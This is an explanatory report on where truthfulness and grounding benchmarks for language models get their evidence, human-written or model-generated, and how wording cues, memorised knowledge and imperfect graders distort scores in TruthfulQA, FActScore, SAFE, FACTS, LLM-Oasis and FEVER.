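# Human-written and model-generated evidence in tests of language model truthfulness and grounding

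## What evidence does in a truthfulness test, and who can write it

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. People now use these models to answer questions and summarise documents, and some of what the models produce is false. Every test researchers run for this needs an evidence source, which is the text used to decide what is true. People can write that text, as they do encyclopedia articles and news reports, or a language model can generate it. The choice can raise or lower a score for reasons that have little to do with how truthful the tested model is.

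The answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is Canberra, though many people would say Sydney. Evidence can play three roles in a test that uses this question.

In the first role, evidence is a document that the model reads. The designer gives the model an article about Canberra, asks the question, and checks whether the answer follows from the article. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) presents a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule) of this type. It has 860 public and 859 private prompts, all written by people, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The prompts typically instruct the model to use only the document.

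Evidence can also go only to the grader. The model sees just the question, and a person or a second model compares its answer with a reference. For questions about images in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), human annotators listed the facts that bear on a good answer, and an automated judge checked each response against the list. One list dated the introduction of a Mexican locomotive to 1949, so a response that dated it to 1939 counted as a contradiction. A mistake in such a list carries over into the grade, whatever the model answers.

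In the third role, the evidence is the set of candidate answers. The model gets "Canberra" and "Sydney" and has to favour one. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, adds up the probabilities the model assigns to the true and false reference answers and computes the true answers' share of the total. If "Canberra" gets a probability of 0.03 and "Sydney" 0.01, the score is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. Some researchers instead give the model single true or false statements, without a question, and record its internal activity. In both designs the tested model reads both the true and the false texts, so it can use any difference in how they are written.

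### Truthfulness and grounding

Truthfulness concerns whether a model's statements match the facts. Lin and colleagues judge models against the literal truth about the real world, and they count "No comment" as truthful because it asserts nothing false. Grounding concerns whether the evidence given to the model supports its statements. *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2024) calls a claim grounded if it traces back to a knowledge base the user has picked, and factual if it traces back to commonly agreed world knowledge.

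Truthfulness and grounding differ when the document is wrong. If a document names Sydney as the capital of Australia and a model is asked what the capital is according to the document, "Sydney" is grounded but false, while "Canberra" is true but ungrounded. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use a made-up document in which the 2024 Summer Olympics take place on Mars, and ask where the document places them. They class the answer "Paris" as a hallucination, even though it is factually correct, because it contradicts the input.

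Some tests use false documents because a true one cannot show whether a model read the answer or remembered it. Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with the Eiffel Tower in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*. If the prompt accurately describes Paris and the model places the tower in Paris, the answer may come from the prompt, from memory or from both. If the prompt implies that the tower stands in Rome, a model has little reason to answer "Rome" unless it used the prompt. Such deliberately false evidence is called counterfactual evidence. *aiXamine* (2025) describes a test in which a passage says that wood is magnetic and the model is marked correct if its answer agrees with the passage.

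Following a false document is correct in that test but a fault in many other settings. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the reporter recounts posting an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating technology journalists on his personal website, with himself in first place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating it to anyone who asked.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) shows that a quotation can support a false answer. Its system, GopherCite, answers questions and quotes web pages in support. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Human raters found 59.3% of its answers to TruthfulQA questions plausible and supported by the quotation, but only 22.4% truthful. One reason is that few people publish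 pages saying that Red Bull doesn't make you grow wings, so the system has little to quote in support of the true answer.

### Four ways to make evidence

The oldest method is to select text that people have already written. For their questions about general knowledge, Cheng and colleagues accept only answers that Wikipedia explicitly supports, because they assume, as many do, that every large model has trained on Wikipedia. The designer doesn't have to pay for writing, but does have to pay people to find, read and label the passages. *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?* (2023) describes such human annotation as valuable but costly at scale. Designers can select passages by topic, publisher and date, but have very little control over length, wording or how deep in the article the answer sits. The source's editors check the text first and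 the annotators check it again, but neither check is perfect. Menick and colleagues point out that even Wikipedia contains errors, and that no list of trusted sources would cover every claim of interest.

Editing starts from a human passage and changes as little as possible. For its PFaithBench test, *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) takes a passage that contains the answer and makes a copy that does not, by substituting, removing or blurring the key information, then verifies the result by hand. In an article on Australia, "the capital is Canberra" might become "the capital is an inland city". Because the two versions are otherwise identical, any difference in the model's answers has to come from the edited words. No other method that starts from natural prose isolates a single fact so well. Software can swap names cheaply in bulk, but somebody still has to read the results, because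 a swap can make the passage contradict itself. If "Sydney" replaces "Canberra" in one sentence, the next may still describe the parliament on Lake Burley Griffin.

A model can also write the evidence from scratch or rewrite a human text. Monea and colleagues began with 21,308 false facts and had a language model write paragraphs that imply them, including a harder version in which the reader needs two steps of reasoning to reach the false fact. Having people write that many paragraphs would be a very large job. A designer can use the prompt to set the claim, length and tone, but can't control everything else the model includes or its habits of style.

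When a model writes the evidence, the main expense is checking it rather than writing it. To avoid paying for human demonstrations, Menick and colleagues had a model produce tens of thousands of candidate answers with quotations, then paid people to pick out the good ones, which yielded about 5,000 examples. They were building training data, but test designers face the same trade-off. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) re-examines an older set of true and false statements that includes science statements written by ChatGPT and verified by two people. Designers may also have another model do the checking, which is cheaper still but lets through any error the two models share.

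The fourth method fills templates from a database. A person writes a sentence with gaps, and a script fills them in. Wikidata, a public database, stores facts as triplets of subject, relation and object, such as (Australia, capital, Canberra). *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) uses the template "The capital city of {country} is {city}" and other wordings of the same fact. Each item costs almost nothing to produce. In *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?*, annotators wrote one or two question templates for each of 300 relations, and a script turned them into 1.3 million examples. A filter then removed questions whose answers did not appear in the matching Wikipedia article.

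Templates give the designer almost complete control over form:

- *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) puts each correct and each incorrect pairing into both an affirmative and a negated sentence, so that the word "not" turns up about equally often in true and false statements. It adds statements about invented entities, which are neither true nor false.
- *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (2024) asks "In what city was Barack Obama born?" instead of "Where", since "Where" has several correct answers.

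Database editors have more or less checked the facts, and the designer checks each template once, so clumsy wording in one template affects thousands of statements. Templates also make the statements less realistic. Servedio and colleagues object that we can learn little about looser prose from fixed wording, and that random substitution produces falsehoods no model would come up with, such as that a zebra flies to get around.

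Real tests mix these methods. *Automatic Question-Answer Generation for Long-Tail Knowledge* (2024) takes human-supplied facts about obscure subjects from Wikidata and uses GPT-3 to turn them into questions. This report calls text "model-generated" if a model worded it, wherever the facts came from.

### Two kinds of leakage, and how to measure them

Style leakage occurs when surface features of a text reveal the right answer without anyone checking its content. For example, a test might have a hundred questions about capitals, with true answers typed by a person ("Canberra", "Ottawa", "Ankara") and false ones written by a model ("The capital of Australia is Sydney, its largest and best-known city."). A system that always picked the shorter answer would get full marks without knowing any geography. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in the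 question-answering part of HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, where hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and accurate ones average 2.3.

Knowledge leakage is an overlap between the evidence and what a model already knows, which lets the model score higher without using the evidence. For example, a model given an article on Canberra and asked for Australia's capital answers correctly. If it still answers "Canberra" when the article is replaced with a soup recipe, the first answer doesn't show that it used the article.

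The leak can also come from the model that generates the evidence. Some fact-checking systems have a model write a hypothetical document about a claim, then use it to search for real documents. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025) compares these generated documents with the official evidence. For between 27.6% and 83.5% of claims, depending on the model and the set of claims, the generated document contained sentences that the official evidence entails. The systems did markedly better on those claims than on the others, as one would expect if the model that wrote the documents remembered the facts.

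A researcher can test for leakage with a partial-input probe, a simple classifier trained on only part of each item, such as the answers without the questions. If each question has one true and one false answer, guessing gets about 50 out of 100 right. If the probe gets 70, the answers alone carry a good deal of information about which is true.

That result is easy to overinterpret. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) studies natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. In this task, a high probe score means that a model could do well while ignoring half the input, but the paper found that models given the full input often used it anyway.

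A low score from a classifier that sees only part of the input does not show that a test is free of giveaways either, because a giveaway can lie in the combination of two parts. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), a classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair reached 70.10% accuracy, compared with 88.28% for the full input. Adding one word from the first sentence raised accuracy from 70.10% to 74.6%, so a check of the second sentence alone would miss whatever that word gave away.

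Researchers often report probe results as AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a classifier scores a random true item above a random false one. Suppose a probe gives three true answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The true answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy can mislead when the classes are uneven. If 90 of 100 statements are true, a classifier that calls everything true is 90% accurate but has an AUC of 0.5. Namjoo and colleagues use AUC as their main measure of leakage for this reason.

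Closed-book accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly with no evidence supplied. If a model answers 85 of 100 questions correctly with documents and 70 without, the documents brought a net gain of 15, and memory may account for most of the 85. If a designer reports only the 85, readers can't tell how much the documents helped.

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Take the probability the model gave to each word (strictly, each token) as it came, find the geometric mean, and turn it upside down:

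$$\text{perplexity} = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N\right)^{-1/N}$$

If a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. A choice among four equally likely words has the same perplexity. Model-generated text usually has lower perplexity than human-written text, so perplexity is a rough marker of authorship. Servedio and colleagues also use it as a marker of plausibility, and prefer false statements with low perplexity because a model might produce them.

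Perplexity does not measure truth, though the two correlate on some tests. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built statements on the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" and compared their truth with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave them. The correlation was 0.85 for these statements but −0.63 when "not" was inserted, because the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in".

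### Why a raw difference in scores explains little

Suppose a designer runs the capitals test twice, once with encyclopedia articles as evidence and once with passages written by a model. The reader, the model that answers from the evidence, gets 80 of 100 questions right with the articles and 90 with the generated passages. This difference alone doesn't show that models prefer model-written text.

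But the articles run to 600 words and the passages to 80. The prompt for each passage contained the question, so the answer is in the first sentence, whereas the encyclopedia gives it after a paragraph on climate. A few of the generated passages may also be wrong, which lowers the score if the reader follows them but has no effect if the reader already knows the capital. Length, fit to the question and correctness all changed along with authorship, so the ten-point gap reflects their combined effects.

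Truthfulness and authorship can be even harder to separate when the answers themselves are the evidence. Namjoo and colleagues describe MedHallu, a medical benchmark that pairs a reference conclusion from an existing research question set with a hallucinated answer written by a model. Because a model wrote every false answer, a classifier that had learned only to recognise model prose could do well on the benchmark.

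Designers can separate some of these factors. Cutting the encyclopedia articles to 80 words around the answer would show how much of the gap came from length and focus. Having a model reword each human passage comes closer to testing authorship alone, provided someone checks that the new version has the same facts and length.

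## How published benchmarks obtain their evidence

Most published benchmarks divide the work between people and models. People may choose the documents while a model grades the answers, or a model may write the questions while the answers are checked against human-written pages. Labeling a whole benchmark "human-written" or "synthetic" hides this division, so it is more useful to know who wrote the questions, who wrote the evidence, who checked it and what the grader compares.

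### Questions and answer keys written by researchers

Lin and colleagues wrote all 817 TruthfulQA questions themselves, in 38 categories that include health, law, finance and conspiracies. They began with questions that some people would answer falsely and tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. They dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437, and used what they had learned to write another 380 without testing them. More than half of the questions were therefore chosen because GPT-3 had trouble with them. This selection explains only part of GPT-3's poor result, since its average truth score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.21 over the whole test and 0.28 on the untested questions.

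TruthfulQA uses a literal standard of truth, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false because it is true only within astrology. For each question, the researchers took true answers from Wikipedia or another listed source, such as a Cleveland Clinic page on whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They then added versions with more or less detail, so the true answers to "Where is Walt Disney's body?" range from a named cemetery to "in the U.S." For false answers, they also searched the web for misconceptions, superstitions and conspiracy theories, and found claims that Disney is frozen or lies under a Pirates of the Caribbean ride. People wrote both the true and the false answers, but surface cues could still distinguish them.

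Two outside researchers checked TruthfulQA's questions and answer key. One chose between a true and a false answer for 100 questions and disagreed with the key on 7. The other answered 250 questions with access to the internet, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of those answers false. Both spent under two minutes per question, so some of the mismatches were probably their own mistakes. After rewording 43 questions, Lin and colleagues estimated that careful readers would disagree with 2 to 6% of their evaluations, so a gap of two or three points between models could be due to the answer key.

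The researchers graded free-form answers without knowing which model had produced them. They gave each answer one of 13 labels, each with a fixed score, such as 0.9 for "mostly true" and 0.1 for a mixture of true and false. Answers scoring 0.5 or more count as truthful. The best model in 2021 was truthful on 58% of questions and the human participant on 94%.

Lin and colleagues also trained a smaller GPT-3 to grade answers, using the reference answers and about 15,500 model answers that people had labelled. It agreed with the human label on 96% of the largest GPT-3's answers under the standard prompt, but on only 80% when the prompt asked for something like a blog post. The grader may therefore be less accurate on current chat models, which tend to write long answers.

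### Wikipedia as the reference

A list of reference answers is little help when a model writes a whole page. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, instead break the page into small claims and look each one up. They picked 183 people from Wikidata, all with Wikipedia pages, and prompted models with "Tell me a bio of" and the person's name. InstructGPT, another OpenAI model, split each biography into atomic facts, meaning short sentences with one piece of information each, and human annotators corrected the splits. Freelance fact-checkers then searched English Wikipedia and labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score of a biography y is

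$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of atomic facts in } y \text{ that Wikipedia supports}}{\text{number of all atomic facts in } y}$$

A model's score is the average over the people it writes about, excluding refusals. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers, 71.5%. Irrelevant facts count in the denominator, which lowers PerplexityAI's score the most because it often copies search results that have little to do with the person. Among the facts the checkers considered relevant, Wikipedia supported about 85% of PerplexityAI's and 65% of ChatGPT's.

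Min and colleagues hold that a fact should count as supported relative to a source that readers trust, and they don't claim to measure truth in general. They assume that support is never debatable, that all facts matter equally and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, makes the same assumptions. A wrong nationality therefore lowers a model's score no more than a wrong film credit does, and a model can raise its score by writing less.

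Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic grader. It retrieves five passages from the person's page in a copy of Wikipedia dated 1 April 2023, then uses a model to judge whether each fact is true. When ChatGPT graded its own biographies without the passages, it gave them a score of 90.1%, compared with 58.3% from the human checkers. With the passages, its estimate fell to 65.1%. A model that grades from its own knowledge evidently accepts many of the errors it would make itself.

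The comparison with human writers is less informative. Human-written biographies scored well above every model's, but Min and colleagues took them from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. The reference also came from Wikipedia, so a high score was almost guaranteed.

### Web search as the reference

A language model wrote LongFact's prompts, which ask for long, detailed answers on 38 topics. The benchmark's grader, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), checks those answers against the web. According to *PASS-FC* (2025), a model splits each answer into self-contained facts, discards those that don't bear on the prompt, and writes a series of Google queries to check the rest. Bang and colleagues say the original version of SAFE used GPT-3.5 for this. People wrote many of the pages that the search finds, but nobody selects or checks them for the test.

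LongFact also corrects FActScore's bias towards short answers. Its measure, F1@K, combines precision (the share of facts that are supported) with recall (the number of supported facts divided by K, a length that people are thought to want, and capped at 1):

$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}, \qquad P=\frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R_K=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right)$$

S is the number of supported facts and N is the number of unsupported ones. With K set to 100, an answer with 40 supported and 10 unsupported facts has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.4 and a score of 0.53. An answer with 8 supported and 2 unsupported facts has the same precision but scores 0.15.

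SAFE reads the short snippets on the search results page without opening the pages themselves, so its evidence is more limited than "the web" suggests. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) gives an example in which repetitive snippets led SAFE to accept that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. The paper chose this example to promote a competing grader, so the example does not show how often such errors happen, but the competing grader also agreed with human annotators more often overall than SAFE did.

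Searching the whole web may not change scores much. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a search of Wikipedia because of a tight budget. Its counts of supported facts per answer correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, and its counts of unsupported facts at 0.82. The paper concluded that the change had very little impact. However, a lower correlation for unsupported facts is what one would expect if the web confirms things that Wikipedia leaves out. A correlation between totals also doesn't show that the two graders agreed about the same facts.

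Newer benchmarks still use live search. *DailyReport* (2026), which tests agents that search the web and write reports, extracts factual claims from each report and scores the share that a grader can verify. The grader searches for web pages and opens them, which avoids the problem with snippets. It also treats the pages cited in the report as key sources, alongside others it finds, so the tested agent helps choose the evidence used to grade it.

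### Documents supplied with the task

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* avoids the search problem by fixing the document in advance. Hired writers found documents on the web and wrote requests about them, such as "What did the first circuit conclude?" for a text on medical marijuana prosecutions. They had to avoid requests that need expertise, mathematics or creativity. A manual review of every item then removed those that broke the rules, along with scanned documents that had become unreadable. The documents average 2,500 tokens.

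Judge models compare the response directly with the document and the request, without a reference answer, and mark the whole response inaccurate if it contains a single unsupported claim. A response with 29 supported claims out of 30 would get 97% under FActScore's formula and zero here. A model could avoid unsupported claims by saying almost nothing, so the judges also fail responses that don't properly address the request.

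These documents came from the web, so models may have seen them in training. The designers reply that the requests are new, that the test measures whether a response keeps to the document, and that the comparison is fair because all leading models trained on web data. The last point supports the ranking more than the scores, which earlier exposure to the documents can still raise.

Cheng and colleagues kept the same prompts for the second version, in December 2025, but replaced the judges. The first version used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash led the first version's early results with 83.6%. In the second version, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, ahead of GPT-5 (69.6%) and the newer Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Because the judges changed, the lower scores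 don't mean that models got worse.

Nor are the new judges very accurate. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 320 responses that people had already labelled. Their published rates imply the following counts:

| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses wrongly rejected (of 252) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 76% |
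| Approving everything | 0 | 0 | 79% |

Cheng and colleagues chose judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded responses. They did this because a judge that approved every response would have matched the human labels most often but caught no ungrounded responses. A single verdict is weak evidence, and even the ranking of models is reliable only if the judges make similar mistakes about every model.

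The rest of the FACTS suite mixes human and model work more thoroughly. FACTS Parametric has 2,104 questions based on real user interest and provides no document to answer them from. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers using a search tool. Three people then checked each answer and had to find a Wikipedia page that confirms it. In FACTS Search, which allows web searches, people wrote only 328 of the 1,884 questions. Automated pipelines generated the rest from Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts, and three people checked each answer. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on both, with 76.4% on Parametric and 83.8% on Search.

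As with TruthfulQA, the choice of filter may affect how models rank. Cheng and colleagues removed every FACTS Search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. That model then had the lowest accuracy of the 15 they list, at 60.0%, perhaps partly because of this filter.

### Passages falsified by a model

LLM-Oasis tests whether a system can tell a true passage from a false one, so its designers needed a large supply of false passages. In the earlier FEVER benchmark, people altered Wikipedia sentences by hand. Scirè, Bejgu and colleagues (2024), in *Truth or Mirage?*, gave the job to GPT-4. They took a random five-sentence passage from each of 81,275 English Wikipedia pages, chosen from the most visited in 2023, and used a single prompt with four steps:

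1. List the claims in the passage, each in 15 words or fewer.
2. Alter one important claim so that it becomes false in a subtle way.
3. Write a paraphrase of the passage from the true claims.
4. Write a second version that includes the false claim and otherwise stays as close as possible to the paraphrase.

Scirè and colleagues built 81,275 pairs of true and false passages. They had GPT-4 paraphrase the true passages too, because models may have memorised the original wording and a search tool could find it. GPT-4 therefore wrote both passages in each pair, so a classifier can't succeed just by recognising model prose.

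The prompt forbids simple negations and changes to names, dates or numbers, but GPT-4 did not always follow it. In the paper's running example, the claim that Brazil contains 60% of the Amazon rainforest becomes the claim that most of the forest lies in Peru. In another example, GPT-4 changed "Plants are biological agents that affect skin" to "Plants are chemical agents that affect skin". The false passage says that "chemical agents like plants" can damage the skin, which is arguably true of some plants, such as poison ivy. It also leaves out animals, which the true passage mentions, so the two differ in more than the intended error.

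Human annotators helped validate the data and produced a gold set of about 2,000 items for testing models. That is a little over 1% of the number of generated passages, so people can't have caught most individual errors in the rest, which Scirè and colleagues offer mainly as training data. On the gold set, GPT-4o reached up to 60% accuracy without retrieved evidence and 68% with it.

### When a real page supports a false answer

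Human authorship does not make a page suitable as evidence, as GopherCite's Red Bull answer showed. Menick and colleagues designed the system in a way that makes this kind of error likely. GopherCite sends the question to Google Search and uses the pages it returns without checking how trustworthy the sources are. Human raters then see the answer, the quotation and the title of the page. They are told to mark an answer as supported if the evidence convinces them that all of it is true, and as unsupported if they happen to know that it is false. The rating therefore depends partly on what each rater knows. A short quotation also omits the surrounding text that would have shown that the sentence was a joke, a metaphor or part of a story.

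For many TruthfulQA questions, a system could make a false answer appear supported by quoting a source out of context. One question asks what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, and GPT-3 answered with the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for his fiction. Lin and colleagues cite Wikipedia's article on the laws as the source for the true answer, that no such rules exist, but a system could quote the laws from the same article as evidence for the false one. A spoof news story is riskier because it imitates real reporting, and a single sentence from it may contain no sign of the joke.

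A careful human grader can often tell a quoted opinion from a fact. PerplexityAI's biography of the actor Chadwick Boseman repeated a Guardian writer's praise as fact. Wikipedia quotes that praise, but Min and colleagues' fact-checkers marked the sentence unsupported because it was an opinion. Such problems made up 5 of the 30 PerplexityAI errors that the researchers examined. SAFE has less context because it receives only a snippet of the page.

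### Gaps, errors and age

FActScore treats a claim that Wikipedia omits the same as one it contradicts. This is reasonable for a film star, whose article would almost certainly mention a major role, but an obscure person's article may omit true facts simply because it is short. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people. Three turned out to be true, including the claim that Hibo Wardere, a campaigner against female genital mutilation, had published a memoir.

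With only 30 facts, the real share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. Still, gaps of this size can't explain why ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least-known. If a tenth of the remaining 84% of facts were true after all, the 16% would rise only to about 24%.

Wikipedia also sometimes contradicts itself. In the article on the Australian politician Tim Fischer, the text gave 2009 as the year he became ambassador to the Holy See, while a table gave 2008. Either year could pass or fail depending on which passage the grader retrieves. Such contradictions break FActScore's assumption of a consistent source, but they seem to be rare in biographies. Only 1 of the 30 PerplexityAI errors came from an inconsistent article.

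Sources can also go out of date. TruthfulQA's grading guide uses "Who won the 2024 Presidential Election?" as an example question. Under the guide, the reply "I have no comment" would have scored 1.0 for informativeness in 2021, because the question had no answer yet, but would score 0.1 today. Cheng and colleagues try to avoid this problem by choosing stable facts, and for FACTS Search they kept only questions whose answers their checkers expected to hold for five years.

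Live search keeps the evidence current but makes grades harder to reproduce. *PASS-FC* notes that Google's results may change over time, so the same answer could get a different grade later. Whether to use live search depends on the purpose of the test. Bang and colleagues consider it well suited to checking answers against current information, but they want fixed references for their LongWiki test, which measures whether a model departs from what it learned in training.

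### When a model wrote the page

A fixed copy can also contain less model-generated text than live search results. FActScore's copy of Wikipedia dates from about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which left little time for text from ChatGPT to get into the articles. A grader that searches the web today lacks this protection, and SAFE does not check who wrote a page in any of its three steps.

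Evidence found by searching can be circular. For example, a model might invent an award for an actor, and someone might publish the text. If another model later makes the same claim, a grader that searches for the award can find that page and mark the claim as supported. A single page can be enough, as the invented hot-dog ranking showed.

This could give equally truthful models different scores. Suppose two models each make 1,000 claims, of which 800 are true. Both should score 80%. The search finds pages that repeat 20 of the first model's 200 false claims, so that model scores 82%. The second model makes the same sort of mistakes as the models that wrote the pages, so the search confirms 60 of its false claims and it scores 86%.

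How far the scores are off depends on how often a search returns a page that repeats the false claim being tested, not on how much of the web models have written. A million generated pages of correct recipes would not distort the scores. I expect searches to return pages repeating the false claim most often for obscure subjects, where there may be no human-written page to contradict the claim.

It would help to save a copy of every page the grader reads, so that others can check it, and to require support from more than one independent source.

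FACTS Grounding is less affected by false or model-written documents, because it tests only whether the document supports the model's response. LLM-Oasis depends on the accuracy of its Wikipedia passages, but it uses popular pages, where readers are more likely to notice mistakes.

The table lists where each part of these benchmarks comes from. In four of them, the designers supply no false statements because the test consists of finding the ones the model produces.

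| Benchmark | Questions | Evidence | False statements | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Researchers, partly filtered with GPT-3 | Wikipedia and other cited pages | Researchers, with the help of web searches | Researchers, a trained GPT-3, or the probabilities of the reference answers |
| FActScore | One template, with names from Wikidata | English Wikipedia | Tested model's own errors | Fact-checkers, or a model with retrieved passages |
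| LongFact with SAFE | Language model | Google Search snippets | Tested model's own errors | GPT-3.5 in the original version |
| FACTS Grounding, second version | Hired writers | Web documents chosen by the writers | Tested model's own errors | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 |
| FACTS Search | Hired writers (328) and automated pipelines (1,556) | Reference answers from the writers, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph | Tested model's own errors | Gemini 2.0 Flash, against the reference answer |
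| LLM-Oasis | None; the system judges a passage | Wikipedia passages, paraphrased by GPT-4 | GPT-4, one altered claim per passage | Comparison with the true or false label, on a gold set checked by people |

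## What the wording alone gives away

If the false statements in a test contain the word "not" more often than the true ones, a program that only counts "not" will beat guessing without checking any facts. Researchers look for such cues with partial-input probes. The problem predates model-written benchmarks, and one of the best-studied cases is FEVER, a benchmark of human-written claims.

### How FEVER's false claims gave themselves away

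For *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), 50 annotators wrote and labelled 185,445 claims. To write a claim, an annotator took a random sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page and restated one fact from it. The annotator then wrote altered versions of the claim by rewording it, negating it, making it more general or more specific, or swapping a person, thing or relation for a similar or dissimilar one. Annotators who did not know the source sentence then searched Wikipedia and labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info".

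The easiest way to make a true claim false is to add "not". In trials, most annotators had difficulty writing any other kind of negation, so Thorne and colleagues changed the interface to highlight altered claims that contained the word. Even so, in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training set are in refuted claims, although only about 20% of the training claims are refuted. The share is even higher for "yet to" (90%), "failed to" (88%) and "refused to" (87%). Perhaps annotators who avoided "not" used these phrases to negate claims instead.

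To find these phrases, Schuster and colleagues ranked pairs of words by a measure called local mutual information. For a word pair w and a label l,

$$\text{LMI}(w,l) = p(w,l)\,\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}$$

The logarithm is large when the label is much more common with the phrase than it is overall. The factor p(w,l), how often the phrase and the label occur together, keeps very rare phrases from ranking highest. Eight of the top ten phrases for refuted claims express a negation or a failure to do something.

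A classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018, correctly labelled 61.7% of the claims in FEVER's development set from the claim alone. Guessing gets 33.3%, because the three labels are equally common in that set.

BERT was trained on Wikipedia, so it may have classified some claims as false using facts from there. To see how much such knowledge helps, Schuster and colleagues trained an older kind of classifier twice, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones. Using random representations lowered accuracy only from 57.3% to 54.1%. A classifier could still learn facts from FEVER's training claims, but Thorne and colleagues kept all the claims from each Wikipedia page in the same part of the data, so few of those facts would help with the test claims. Most of the claim-only score therefore seems to come from wording.

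Thorne and colleagues' own system got 50.91% of the labels right. It searched Wikipedia, picked out sentences and used them to choose a label. The 50.91% counts a correct label even if the system picked the wrong sentences. Thorne and colleagues call this the accuracy "if we ignore the evidence", so readers could easily mistake it for a claim-only score. When the system must also pick the right sentences, the figure drops to 31.87%. A claim-only model probably beat this system because BERT is a much stronger classifier than those available to Thorne and colleagues.

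The stricter scoring rule gives some protection against claim-only models. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition in which a correct "supported" or "refuted" label earned a point only if the system also returned a complete set of evidence. A claim-only model returns no evidence, so it can score at most 33.33%, by labelling every "not enough info" claim correctly. A system could still search for sentences that share words with the claim, return them as evidence and base its label on the phrase "failed to" in the claim.

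Models do perform better when they see evidence along with the claim. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, scores 61.50% with claims alone and 88.93% with claims and evidence. The paper attributes the bias to FEVER's artificial claims, but it also finds that claims in other fact-checking collections partly give away their labels, so artificial writing can't be the only cause.

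Schuster and colleagues also built a test that can't be solved from the claim alone. For each original claim and its evidence, they wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that state a contrary fact. For example, an original FEVER claim and its evidence say that Tim Roth is an English actor, and the new claim and evidence say he is American. Matching each claim with each piece of evidence gives two supported and two refuted items. Every claim appears once with each label, so its wording can't predict the answer. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on this test. A leading system from the competition fell from 81.8% on ordinary FEVER claims to 58.7%, and a BERT model given the evidence fell from 86.2% to 58.3%.

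Memorized facts may also contribute to that drop. Much of the new evidence is false, so a model that relies on memorized facts about Tim Roth will fail too. When Schuster and colleagues reweighted the training claims so that "did not" and similar phrases no longer predicted a label, BERT's score on the new test rose by only 3.3 points.

Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid the same problem in *FEVEROUS*, a successor to FEVER with 87,026 claims, also written by people. They had noticed that annotators strongly prefer to write true claims, so they specified whether the first of every three claims had to be true or false, in equal numbers. They also checked for associations between words and labels during annotation. A claim-only BERT model reached 58%, compared with 56% for always answering "supported". The claim-only model closed about 43% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect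 score on FEVER, but only about 5% on FEVEROUS.

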